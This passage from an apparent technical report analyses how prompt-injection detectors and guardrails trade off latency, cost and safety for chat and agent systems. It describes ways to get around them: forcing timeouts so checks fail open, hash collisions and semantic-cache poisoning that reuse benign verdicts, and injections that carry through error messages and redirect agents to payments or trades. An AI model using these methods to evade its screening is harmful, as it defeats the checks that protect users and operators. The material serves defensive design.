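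Products differ in which risk they accept by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. In the default synchronous mode, the service scans each piece of the answer before sending it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background, and blocks later pieces once it finds a violation. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, because the user may already have received it.

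According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, NeMo Guardrails by default splits streamed output into pieces of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and sends each piece to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user has already received the text. An alternative setting checks each piece before sending it.

OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library waits for every check to finish by default. OpenAI warns that if a developer turns on streaming, text that breaks the rules may appear briefly before a check stops it.

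Checking an answer in smaller pieces shortens the wait for the first text but raises the cost. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and a 1.5-second judge checks each piece before the user sees it. With 200-token pieces, the first text appears 3.5 seconds after the model starts writing. With 50-token pieces, it appears after 2 seconds, but a 1,000-token answer takes 20 checks instead of 5, and the judge processes its instructions again in every check. NVIDIA's example settings also repeat the last 50 tokens of the previous piece for context, or the last 20 with the smaller pieces. With that overlap and 1,000 tokens of instructions, the judge processes 6,200 input tokens for the answer in large pieces and about 21,400 in small ones.

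Smaller pieces can also make the whole answer slower. The model generates a 50-token piece every half second, but the judge takes 1.5 seconds to check it. If the checks run in sequence, the full answer takes about 30 seconds to appear instead of 10. With 200-token pieces, the judge keeps up and the answer is complete after 11.5 seconds. Streaming in small pieces therefore requires a detector that can check each piece faster than the model generates it.

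Bedrock's agents check much smaller pieces still, by default every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. That is about 12 tokens, which the same model would write in an eighth of a second. Albrethsen and colleagues measured an average of 235 milliseconds per call for Bedrock's prompt attack filter, which would halve the speed of the stream if the checks ran one after another, though calls from within Amazon's own network may be quicker. A 1,000-character answer would take 20 calls. If Amazon bills each call as at least one text unit, checking the answer this way costs 20 times as much as checking it in one call. An operator can avoid most of the added delay and cost by setting a longer interval.

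### Holding an agent before its next action

A late verdict has more chances to be useful with an agent, because the agent usually has to process a poisoned page, choose an action and write a tool call before any harm occurs. The application can run the scan during that time, but no verdict can recall an email the agent has already sent.

When the agent fetches the fake documentation page from the first section, the application starts the judge and the model's next step at the same time. The judge takes 1.5 seconds. If the model takes 2 seconds to produce a payment instruction, the verdict arrives first and the application can block the payment. If the model takes only 0.5 seconds, the instruction is ready a second before the verdict, and an application that doesn't wait will make the payment before the judge flags the page as an attack.

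The scan has to finish before the next action with outside effects, which gives this formula:

added latency = scan time − time until the next action with outside effects, or zero if the scan finishes first

An agent often takes several harmless steps before such an action. Suppose the model takes 0.5 seconds to decide to search the user's files, the search takes 0.2 seconds, and the model then takes 1 second to draft an email. The email is ready 1.7 seconds after the page arrived, so a 1.5-second scan adds no delay, even though the scan takes longer than either of the model's steps.

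It is hard to tell which actions are harmless. Even opening a web page can leak private data, because a hijacked model can put the data in the page's address, which is sent to the attacker's server. Google's Chrome team addresses this with a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. An application without such a rule would have to treat every web request as an action with outside effects, and a browsing agent makes one at almost every step.

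If the scanner flags the page, the application has to remove it and discard everything the model produced after processing it, including notes and plans, because that output could restate the attacker's instruction in the model's own words. It also has to undo any file changes made after that point.

Research on faster agents has already produced tools for this kind of reversal. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs tool calls in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, before the main model asks for them, and hides the results from the task until a check confirms they are valid. *AOSpec* (2026) also runs predicted tool calls early, using sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and running programs. Anything the sandbox can't isolate is not allowed to run early. Both systems are designed to save time rather than stop attacks, but the same arrangement would suit a slow detector. The agent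 could keep working in the sandbox during the scan, and the application would make its changes permanent only if the detector found no attack.

Google uses both parallel and synchronous checks in Chrome's browsing agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an injection classifier that checks every page the agent sees. The classifier runs while the planning model works out the next action, and it prevents actions based on content it identifies as an attack.

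A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a poisoned page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which uses it to make a new plan. The agent also asks the user to confirm sensitive steps, such as visiting a banking site, signing in with a saved password or completing a purchase.

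The critic can't run in parallel with the planning model because there is no action to check until the plan is complete. The time for one step is:

step time = the longer of page scan and planning + critic time

With a 1.5-second page scan, 2 seconds of planning and an assumed 0.5 seconds for the critic, a step takes 2.5 seconds. Running all three in sequence would take 4 seconds.

Measured agent steps are long enough to leave reasonable room for a parallel scan. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 averaged 3.75 seconds per step over 277 steps in 50 tasks. The paper's guard model, which has 4 billion parameters, took 1.57 seconds per step on an Nvidia A40 GPU to decide whether to run the proposed action, ask the user first or refuse it. Llama Guard 3, which is twice as large but returns only a brief label, took 0.15 seconds.

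Because the Safety Sentry guard checks proposed actions, its time adds to the agent's own. At 5.5 steps per task, the agent alone takes about 21 seconds and the guard adds nearly 9. A scan of incoming tool results that took just as long could run in parallel with the model's step and would usually add no delay. The same is true of BrowseSafe, which answers in under a second. Averages can mislead here too, because a model writing only a short tool call may finish well before its average time, and the scan could then add some delay.

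The guard writes some reasoning, then its decision, then an explanation for the user. Chen and colleagues note that the decision is available before the explanation is complete, so an application can reduce the delay by running an approved action as soon as it reads the decision.

### Using late verdicts to write new rules

After-the-fact scanning can protect later requests but not the one it scans. It has no deadline, so the operator can collect texts into full batches, process them on GPUs that would otherwise sit idle at night, or scan only a share of the traffic.

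Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, combines blocking checks with work that nobody waits for:

1. A set of rules checks the user's message before the main model runs. Each rule is either a text pattern or the vector of an earlier attack, which the system compares with new messages as LangKit does. This adds a median of 11 to 15 milliseconds.
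2. After the main model answers, GPT-4o judges the message and the answer together. The user waits another 0.9 to 1.2 seconds for this verdict.
3. When GPT-4o blocks an answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule for step 1. This takes 1.9 to 2.0 seconds but runs asynchronously, so it delays no one.

The system starts with no rules. In one test, Slater let it learn from 260 harmful requests, and it wrote 159 rules. He then stopped the learning. The rules alone blocked 178 of 260 new requests, or 68.5 percent. The judge caught 81 of the others, and one got past both. The rules also blocked 6 of 260 benign messages.

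Slater argues that the rules gradually take over work from the slow judge. This is true for attacks, but it barely shortens the wait for ordinary users, because a benign message passes the rules and then still waits for the judge. If 2 percent of messages are attacks and the rules stop 68.5 percent of those, only 1.4 percent of all messages skip the judge. The other 98.6 percent are delayed by about a second while the judge runs.

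An operator could remove that wait by making the judge asynchronous too and leaving only the rules in the user's path. In Slater's test, 82 of the 260 new attacks, almost a third, would then have passed unblocked. Even an exact repeat of a new attack could succeed if it arrived within about 3 seconds of the first copy, the time it takes to judge that copy and write a rule.

The results may not carry over to prompt injection. The attacks came from AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful content. Many of the requests have similar wording, which probably made it easier for rules based on half of them to catch the other half. Text-pattern rules also caused most of the false alarms. When the two methods were run separately, patterns blocked 279 of 520 attacks and 5 percent of benign messages, while vector comparisons blocked 36 attacks and no benign messages. A pattern that works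 on short chat messages might flag far more benign text in long web pages.

An attacker who repeatedly wraps harmful requests in common business phrases might also cause the automatic rule-writing system to create a rule that blocks other customers' requests. Slater's design includes a dashboard where staff can review rules and switch them off.

### Deadlines

Synchronous and parallel scanning both need a deadline, the longest time the application will wait for a verdict. If the detector misses the deadline, the application can fail open, which lets the content or action through, or fail closed, which holds it back.

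Customers of Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can connect an external detector that checks every tool call before it runs, according to Microsoft's preview documentation. The detector receives the user's latest message, the chat history, the outputs of earlier tools and the details of the proposed call. In Microsoft's example for developers, an agent is about to email a customer, as the user asked, but with an attacker's address in the blind-copy field. The detector identifies the address and blocks the email before it is sent. Microsoft (2026) describes using its own security product, Defender, as the detector.

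The detector has one second to answer. If it misses that deadline, the agent treats the call as approved and runs the tool, as Microsoft stated when it announced the feature. A judge that always takes 1.5 seconds would never block anything. It would delay each tool call by a full second, and the operator would still pay for every scan. GovTech's fastest judge averaged 1.52 seconds and the Safety Sentry guard 1.57, so both would usually miss the deadline. Llama Guard 3 would normally meet it if the network trip was short.

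Administrators can choose whether to let the agent respond (the default) or block the query when the detector fails or answers late. But according to a note on the same page, the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. The note doesn't mention this setting, so administrators who choose blocking should test it with a deliberately slow detector.

The cost of failing open looks small if timeouts are random:

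effective recall = recall × share of scans that finish in time

If a detector with 90 percent recall fails open on the 1 percent of scans that time out, its effective recall is 89.1 percent. Failing closed can be much more disruptive. An agent task with 50 scans has a 39 percent chance of at least one timeout (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and if each timeout stops the whole task, users will soon demand that the operator turn the detector off. Retrying each timed-out scan once reduces the chance to about 0.5 percent if timeouts are independent, but they often cluster when the detector is overloaded, and retries then add to the load.

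Overload can disable a detector almost completely. In the previous section's example, 800 scans a second arrive at GPUs that can run 660. After about 5 seconds, each new scan would wait more than 1 second. With a one-second deadline, every scan would then finish too late, even with the GPUs working at full capacity. A server that drops expired scans from its queue can still return about 660 verdicts a second, enough for 82 percent of the traffic.

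When an application fails open, an attacker can slow the detector until it times out, instead of waiting for a busy period or trying to fool it. Very long texts need more scans, a judge that reasons in writing may take longer over a confusing text, and a flood of ordinary requests lengthens the queue for everyone. The formula for effective recall no longer applies, because the attacker chooses which scans time out. When an application fails closed, the same methods can make the service unusable, but they don't get an attack through.

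Operators can reduce both risks by limiting the length of each text, the length of the judge's answer, and the share of the queue that any one customer can fill. A sudden rise in timeouts should also trigger an alert, since it may be the only sign of an attack that the detector never finished scanning.

Errors need the same decision as timeouts. If a check fails to run, for example because a developer mistyped the name of the detector's model, OpenAI's Guardrails library reports by default that the check found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it fails open. A strict mode raises an error instead. MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for failing open, *CWE-636*.

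An application can also use both policies. An agent could fail open when searching its own files and fail closed when making a payment, so that timeouts rarely interrupt a task and never let a payment through unscreened. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends checking each sensitive tool call before it runs and failing closed if the review times out or is unavailable.

A system can fail closed without ending the task. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool can require approval from a person or an automated policy. When the agent tries to use that tool, the run pauses and the application saves its state. The run resumes from the same point after the decision. A slow judge could make that decision, and a late verdict would delay one action without losing the agent's earlier work.

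## Reusing verdicts for content already scanned

Applications often receive the same text more than once. A thousand agents may fetch the same documentation page in a day, and an agent may load the same tool descriptions at the start of every session. A verdict cache stores the result of the first scan so the application can look it up instead of running the detector again.

### How a verdict cache works

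A cache handles each text in five steps:

1. It normalises the text, removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces.
2. It computes a hash of the result, a short code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, changing one character gives a completely different code.
3. It looks for a stored entry with the same code.
4. If it finds one that hasn't expired (a hit), the application uses the stored verdict. Otherwise (a miss), the detector scans the text.
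5. After a miss, it stores the new verdict with an expiry time.

NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes a cache of this kind in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. It collapses each run of whitespace into a single space and stores a SHA-256 hash instead of the user's prompt. Cisco AI Defense's *Verdict cache* describes one for LLM judges that holds 4,096 entries and keeps each for 30 seconds by default.

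Normalisation is unsafe if it erases a difference that affects the detector or the main model. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Its key for an image covered the pixel data but not the image's dimensions or colour table, so two different images could share a cache entry. The researchers used this flaw to get an image past a review bot. Deleting invisible characters from text before hashing carries the same risk if the main model still receives them.

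The choice of hash function also affects security. PromptGuard, a small open-source library (not Meta's Prompt Guard), uses MD5, an older function for which attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash. An attacker could submit the harmless input for scanning, then send the other, which would reuse the first one's verdict.

### What the key must include

A verdict depends on the detector as well as the text, so the key that identifies an entry has to cover everything that could change the result.

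| Left out of the key | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| Part of the content | If the key covers only the start of a page, an attacker can add an instruction at the bottom and keep the old benign verdict. |
| Detector version | Attacks that the old version missed still pass after an update. |
| Threshold | A text that scored 0.4 passed at a threshold of 0.5. It still passes after the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3. |
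| Preprocessing | A page that the software once cut off at 256 tokens stays benign after the operator starts scanning whole pages. |

If the cache stores the score instead of the label, the cache key does not need to include the threshold, because the application can apply the current threshold at each lookup.

A judge's version includes both its model and its instructions. The function in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.utils* builds the cache key from the prompt NeMo sends to the judge, so changing the instructions in that prompt changes the key. Cisco's key contains the type of judge, the model, the content and its direction (prompt, answer or tool call). The documentation for KoreShield, a security product, recommends adding the customer's account and the policy version to the key.

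Some detectors need more fields in the key. A key for Sheltron, for example, would have to include the label identifying the text's source.

A customer of a hosted detector may not know which version produced a verdict. Cloudflare, for example, tells customers that the model behind its guardrails may change. A short cache expiry then limits how long an outdated verdict is reused.

### The saving at 60 percent hits

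The average time per text is:

average time = lookup time + miss rate × scan time

If 60 percent of texts are already in the cache and each lookup takes 1 millisecond, a judge that takes 1.5 seconds averages 601 milliseconds per text, and an encoder classifier that takes 18 milliseconds averages 8.2 milliseconds. The same formula gives the average cost. At that hit rate, screening a million 2,000-token texts using GPT-5.6 Luna with a written rationale would cost about $370 plus the cost of the cache, instead of $924.

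A cache saves time only if the hit rate is higher than the lookup time divided by the scan time. In this example, the break-even hit rate is 5.6 percent for the encoder and less than 0.1 percent for the judge. Lookups in a store on another machine can take longer. The example settings in SafeLLM's *L0* set a 200-millisecond timeout, which is long enough for about ten encoder scans.

The p99 improves much less than the average because the slowest requests are nearly all misses. With 60 percent hits, the slowest 1 percent of all requests are the slowest 2.5 percent of misses, so the overall p99 equals the p97.5 of the scans. In general:

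percentile of scan time = 1 − 0.01 ÷ miss rate

| Hit rate | Average with a 1.5-second judge | Overall p99 equals |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1,500 ms | p99 of scans |
| 60% | 601 ms | p97.5 of scans |
| 80% | 301 ms | p95 of scans |
| 98% | 31 ms | p50 of scans |
| 99.5% | 8.5 ms | a lookup |

If the judge always takes 1.5 seconds, the median drops to 1 millisecond once more than half of texts hit the cache, but the p99 stays at 1.5 seconds until more than 99 percent do. The p99 starts to fall at a lower hit rate if the detector's delays have a long tail. If they matched those in AMD's log, an 80 percent hit rate would cut the p99 from 675 milliseconds to about 298.

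Reusing verdicts also reduces the number of GPUs needed. In the example service from the section on hardware, a 60 percent hit rate would reduce the load from 400 scans a second to 160, and the operator could run five GPUs instead of twelve. But when a detector update invalidates every entry, the load immediately returns to 400 scans a second, and five GPUs can run only 275. The queue would grow by up to 125 scans a second until the cache refilled. To avoid this, the operator can rescan the most frequently used texts with the new detector before switching to it.

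### Which texts come back

Tool descriptions, instruction files, popular static pages and documents in a company's knowledge base often recur unchanged. SkillLite's *Module scan_cache*, for example, describes a cache of judge verdicts on skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. Personal emails, most chat messages, and pages that contain a clock or the visitor's name rarely repeat. A newly written attack always misses an exact-match cache, so it gets a full scan. An attacker can also add a random string to each request to force a miss and raise the operator's bill.

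Published hit rates are scarce. *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) reports rates for a three-stage defence tested on 301 prompts. The cache hit rate was 14 percent at the first stage, which received users' text directly, and 53 and 58 percent at the second and third, which processed more standardised text from earlier stages. This cache matched similar texts as well as identical ones, so an exact-match cache would probably have hit less often. A 60 percent hit rate is therefore optimistic for chat messages, though it may be too low for tool descriptions.

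The hit rate also depends on how long entries last. If a text arrives at random times but at a steady average rate, and each entry expires a fixed time after its scan, then:

hit rate = arrivals per lifetime ÷ (1 + arrivals per lifetime)

For a page that agents fetch every ten minutes on average, this gives:

| Lifetime of an entry | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds (Cisco's default) | 5% |
| 1 hour (PromptGuard's default) | 86% |
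| 24 hours (SafeLLM's example) | 99% |

NVIDIA warns that keeping separate caches on several servers reduces the hit rate. If a page arrives 20 times before its cache entry expires, a single cache produces 19 hits, but ten servers that each receive the page twice produce only 10 in total. The operator can send identical texts to the same server or give all servers a shared store, which adds a network trip to each lookup.

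Identical texts that arrive together can also all miss the cache. If a popular page arrives 100 times a second and the judge takes 1.5 seconds, about 150 scans start before the first verdict is ready. A paid version of SafeLLM avoids this by running one scan while the other requests wait for its result.

### Whole documents or segments

A cache can store one verdict for a whole document or one for each segment. Suppose a 3,000-token page has six segments and a clock at the top. If the cache stores one verdict for the page, the screener must rescan all six segments whenever the clock changes. Storing a verdict for each segment reduces that to one scan.

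Reusing verdicts for individual segments works only if a change in one segment leaves the others the same. If the software cuts the text every 512 tokens and an updated timestamp is one token longer, every later boundary moves, so the segment with the timestamp and all those after it change. Cutting at paragraph breaks avoids this. It also lets pages across a website share cached verdicts for the same menus and footers.

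Splitting a page into segments makes a judge process more tokens on the first visit. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token page, ten segments took 30,000 input tokens instead of 21,000. If one segment later changes, the judge processes only that segment and the instructions, which take 3,000 tokens instead of 21,000. This saves 18,000 tokens, twice the 9,000 added on the first visit.

Scanning segments separately can miss attacks spread across several of them, and caching the verdicts doesn't fix this. Caching by segment also requires a detector that scores each segment independently. If a judge uses the rest of the page to assess one paragraph, the cache key must cover the whole page.

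### Judges that consider the user's request

Suppose an email asks the recipient to send a signed contract to an outside address. A judge that receives the user's request can pass the email if the user told the agent to follow the email's instructions, and flag it if the user wanted only a summary. Each verdict is valid only for its own request. If the cache key omits the request, a benign verdict cached in the first case would let the instruction through in the second.

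Adding the request to the key fixes the error but removes most of the hits. If 100 users fetch the same page with differently worded requests, a key based on the page alone gives 99 hits, and a key that includes the request gives none. NeMo's check of the main model's answer also gets few hits, because it processes the user's message together with the answer, and both must repeat. The external detector in Copilot Studio also receives the chat history and earlier tool outputs, so almost every call would be unique. Scheduled agents are an exception, since they may run the same request every hour.

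Most encoder classifiers receive only the text being scanned, so an operator can reuse their verdicts across users. The operator could cache those verdicts but run a new check on each proposed action, using a judge that also receives the user's request.

### Outdated verdicts and changed content

A benign verdict can remain in the cache after the detector that produced it has changed. To avoid reusing such verdicts, Cisco's cache records a counter's value in each entry at the time of the scan. The operator's software raises the counter when it reloads the detector's settings, and the cache then treats entries with an older value as misses.

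Reusing verdicts works poorly if the detector changes constantly. Slater's self-improving system keeps writing new rules, and invalidating the cache after each new rule would leave few cache hits. Since the rules run quickly, an operator could apply them to every text and cache only the slow judge's verdict.

Content can also change after it is scanned but before the agent reads it. If an application looks up saved verdicts by web address, the owner of the fake documentation site could show a harmless page on the first visit and add the payment instruction later. The same trick works if the scanner and the agent download the page separately. The application should download the page once, then hash, scan and pass on that same copy.

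Caching a judge's verdicts creates another risk because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a judge randomly misses a certain attack 10 percent of the time. Without a cache, it would catch the attack for about 90 of 100 users. With a shared cache, an attacker can submit slightly altered versions through an ordinary account until one passes, which takes about ten attempts on average. The attacker then puts that exact version on a web page, and the cache returns the benign verdict to every user until the entry expires.

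A shared cache can also leak information, since a fast response suggests that someone has already submitted the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to detect prefix caching at 8 of 17 model providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all customers. The timing difference would be easier to measure in a verdict cache, where a hit might take 1 millisecond and a miss 1.5 seconds. Adding the customer's account to the key prevents both problems across accounts, but then customers can't reuse each other's verdicts.

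### Caches that match similar texts

A semantic cache converts each text into a vector and reuses the verdict for an earlier text whose vector is close enough, so the two texts don't have to be identical. A page would still match its cached version if only its timestamp had changed, but it might also match if someone had added a malicious sentence.

Research on attacks has focused on semantic caches of answers, not verdicts. The attacker submits a query that resembles a common question but makes the model write a harmful answer, which the cache then returns to other users. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82 percent on AWS, 89 percent on Azure and 87 percent on Alibaba's cloud. The attacker did not know which embedding model the cache used.

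Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that this weakness is inherent. A semantic key is useful because a small edit barely changes it, whereas the same edit would completely change a secure hash. In their test on a trading agent, an attacker planted a cached response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned that response and the agent placed the order.

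A semantic verdict cache would probably be easier to attack than an exact-match one. An attacker could copy a long page that already has a benign verdict and add one malicious sentence, which might change the page's embedding too little to trigger a new scan. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss the problem because nearly all traffic is benign, so nearly every reused verdict would be correct. Giving each user a separate cache wouldn't prevent the attack, since the benign verdict could come from the victim's own earlier visit to the original page.

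Raising the similarity threshold can still leave most cache hits invalid. GPTCache, a popular open-source semantic cache, uses a default threshold of 0.8. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed real prompts at 0.90 and found that only 16 percent of the hits on chatbot prompts and 14 percent on search queries matched an earlier prompt that called for the same answer.

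The defences in this research don't transfer well to cached verdicts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues delete parts of the stored query and check whether it becomes more similar to the new one. An increase suggests that the stored query contains an added instruction. The check blocked 82 to 98 percent of poisoned entries, rejected about 5 percent of valid hits, and added as little as 0.02 milliseconds per hit. But in a verdict cache, the malicious sentence would be in the new text, not the stored one.

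In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compare them with the start of the stored one. They report that this check stopped nearly all attacks and kept more than 90 percent of benign cache hits, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that it blocked under 40 percent of their more fluent attacks. For a judge that gives a one-word verdict, generating the start of a fresh answer would amount to another scan.

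Similarity matching is safer for reusing attack verdicts than clean ones, because a bad match causes a false alarm instead of letting an attack through. Slater, for example, compares new messages with earlier attacks.

### Prefix caching

Prefix caching saves part of the computation for a judge call but doesn't reuse the verdict. The model server stores its computation for the start of a prompt, typically the judge's fixed instructions, and reuses it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI notes that the model still must process the new input and generate a new response. The judge therefore makes a new decision about each text, including an altered version of an earlier page.

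Providers charge less than the normal input price for reused tokens but often more for storing them. The table lists late 2026 prices as multiples of that normal price, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's documentation.

| Models | Reused tokens | Storing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most models | 0.1 | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | same |
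| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | same |
| OpenAI, most models since GPT-5.6 | 0.1 | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0.05 | same |

Google Cloud discounts reused tokens by 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 and later models when the customer sets up the cache explicitly (*Context cache overview*).

OpenAI's recent models can cache a prefix only if it has at least 1,024 tokens, so the 1,000 tokens of instructions in the earlier examples would be slightly too short. Adding 24 tokens of useful instructions would pay for itself almost immediately. By OpenAI's formula, if ten requests share a prefix, extending it to 1,024 tokens saves money if it already has at least 221.

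By default, these models also store the text being scanned, at 1.25 times the input price, even though a judge may never see it again. Developers can avoid the charge by marking the end of the instructions as the only point to cache. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million reused tokens. A million scans would then cost, for input alone:

| Caching | 50-token messages | 2,000-token texts |
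|---|---|---|
| None | $2,100 | $6,000 |
| Default | $227 | $5,102 |
| Instructions only | $202 | $4,102 |

The saving is large for short messages because most of the prompt is fixed. Putting a verdict cache with a 60 percent hit rate in front of the judge would cut the input cost for long texts further, to about $1,640. A second judge stage can also reuse the first stage's prompt, as it does in Claude Code.

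Prefix caching has less effect on latency. In the earlier GPU example, each input token takes 0.08 milliseconds, so reusing 1,000 tokens saves about 80 milliseconds of a 1.5-second judge call.

Any change near the start of a prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. *Silent and Costly* (2026) presents a tool that finds prompt-caching mistakes in agent software. One project put a value that changed with every request near the start of its system prompt, so it never got a cache hit. Instructions should come first, and timestamps, user details and the text to be scanned last.

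Operators who host their own judge also need a secure prefix cache. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that vLLM used a weak hash function for its prefix keys. Finding different prompts with matching keys took about 30 minutes on two CPU cores. An attacker could then make the server reuse stored computation in place of a malicious passage, so the judge would never process it. vLLM's developers have since fixed the flaw.

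## How agents multiply the cost of screening

Screening runs at every step of an agent's task, so a judge that delays a chat answer by 1.5 seconds delays a task with 40 tool calls by a minute. Each of the 40 scans is also another chance of a false alarm.

### Where text enters the loop

After each tool call, the application adds the result to the context (the text the model processes at the next step) and calls the model again. In their study of browser agents, Zhang and colleagues note that a complex task may need "dozens or even hundreds of tool calls" and that each one needs protection.

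Any tool result with outside content can carry an injection, even an error message. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) describes an attack on CaMeL, a system designed to keep outside text away from the model that plans its actions. A restaurant review contained an injection where the program expected only a rating. The program failed to convert the text to a number, and the error message carried the injection to the planning model, which then booked the hotel the attacker had named. A screener that skips failed tool calls would miss this injection.

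### How many tool calls a task makes

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Each request led to an average of 10.8 tool calls. The median was only 2, but 1 percent of requests led to more than 113. Sessions averaged 101 calls, with a median of 25. A larger collection on the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, has slightly lower averages of 8.9 calls per request and 92 per session.

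Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports similar numbers from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and a typical session had about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions.

Agents that work unattended seem to do more per request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 runs of GitHub's cloud agent, which works alone on a request until it finishes. Runs with a usable log averaged 45.6 tool calls.

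An operator may also need more scans than there are tool calls. In 36 test runs described in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), two research agents averaged 14 and 11 search queries per run, but each received about 100 source records. Scanning every record separately would take about 100 scans per run.

### The time added to a 40-call task

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one per step, and each returns 3,000 tokens. This is heavy for a coding agent, since Zhu and colleagues found that the context grew by about 1,750 tokens per tool step, but many web pages are longer. With synchronous scanning:

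added latency per task = number of scans × time per scan

The table compares the total with the time two agents would take for 40 steps. The fast agent takes 3.75 seconds per step, the average Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5. The slow agent takes 28.3 seconds per step, the average in Zhu and colleagues' data, including tool run time.

| Time per scan | Added to the task | Fast agent (150 s) | Slow agent (1,132 s) |
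|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (encoder) | 0.8 s | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| 1.5 s (fast judge) | 60 s | +40% | +5% |
| 4 s (slow judge) | 160 s | +107% | +14% |

The encoder figure assumes that a GPU processes the six windows of each result in one batch. Scanning each result's windows one after another, at 18 milliseconds per window, would add a total of 4.3 seconds to the task, which is still little.

The slow agent's average makes the relative delay from a judge look smaller than it would be for most users, because a few very long tool calls, such as test runs, raise that average. Calls of more than a minute made up 4 percent of all tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. The median step took about 5 seconds, nearly all of it model time, so a judge that takes 1.5 seconds would make it about 30 percent longer.

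A guard model that gives a short answer is slower than the encoder but faster than the judges. In *NEUROFILTER*, a study of privacy filters, Das and Fioretto (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 added 0.38 seconds to a 6.03-second response. At that speed, 40 scans would add about 15 seconds.

### The tokens a judge processes

A judge that receives only the newest result processes each result once:

tokens = 40 × 3,000 = 120,000

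Some attacks become visible only across several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses the errors of its own guard model and attributes 17.5 percent of the missed cases to risks that spread over several steps. An operator can address this by giving the judge every result so far. It then processes 3,000 tokens after the first call, 6,000 after the second and 120,000 after the last:

tokens = 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 3,000 × 40 × 41 ÷ 2 = 2,460,000

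This is 20.5 times as many tokens. The gap widens with longer tasks, because doubling the calls to 80 doubles the first total but roughly quadruples the second, to 9.72 million.

The agent's model also processes the whole history at every step, so its input is the same 2.46 million tokens, not counting its own instructions and output. Prefix caching makes this affordable because each call begins with the same text as the one before, and only the last 3,000 tokens are new.

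A judge that rereads the history can use a prefix cache in the same way. The table assumes that the judge is GPT-5.6 Luna with 1,000 tokens of instructions. For the agent, it assumes the Claude Opus prices in Zhu and colleagues' study ($5 per million input tokens, $6.25 to cache them and $0.50 to reuse them).

| Model call | Input tokens | Input cost, no caching | Input cost, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
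| Judge, newest result only | 160,000 | $0.035 | $0.035 |
| Judge, all results so far | 2,500,000 | $0.55 | $0.086 |
| Agent | 2,460,000 | $12.30 | $1.92 |

Caching doesn't help the judge that receives single results, because its instructions are slightly too short for OpenAI's cache. For the other judge, caching cuts the price of rereading from 16 times that of the simpler method to 2.4 times. Written rationales of 200 tokens would add about a cent to the cost of either. Both judges then cost less than 5 percent of what the agent spends on input, so latency is a bigger problem than cost when the judge is a small model. Using the agent's own model as the judge would cost about $1.95 for rereading and double the bill.

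With caching, a shorter prompt can also cost more than a longer one. If the operator limits the judge to the latest five results, the judge processes 610,000 tokens over the task instead of 2.5 million. But the start of the history now changes at every call, so the cache can't reuse any of it, and the bill rises from $0.086 to $0.13.

Caching mainly saves GPU time for an operator who hosts the judge. The GPU from the earlier example takes 0.08 milliseconds per input token with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it needs 200 seconds to process 2.5 million tokens. A perfect cache cuts this to about 10 seconds, but the server must hold the cached computation between calls. At 0.13 megabytes per token, each running agent's cache grows to almost 16 gigabytes by the end of the task, about the size of the model itself.

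In Zhu and colleagues' data, 97.5 percent of input tokens came from the cache when a step followed a tool result, but only 84 percent when it followed a user's message, because people often pause for longer than the provider keeps the stored text. A judge that runs straight after each tool result should get about the same share of its input from the cache as the agent does. After a long pause, the judge's next call is billed at full price for the whole history.

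### How false alarms and slow scans add up

If errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is:

share of tasks disturbed = 1 − (1 − false positive rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of scans in the task.

| False positive rate per scan | 10 scans | 40 scans | 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 15% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |

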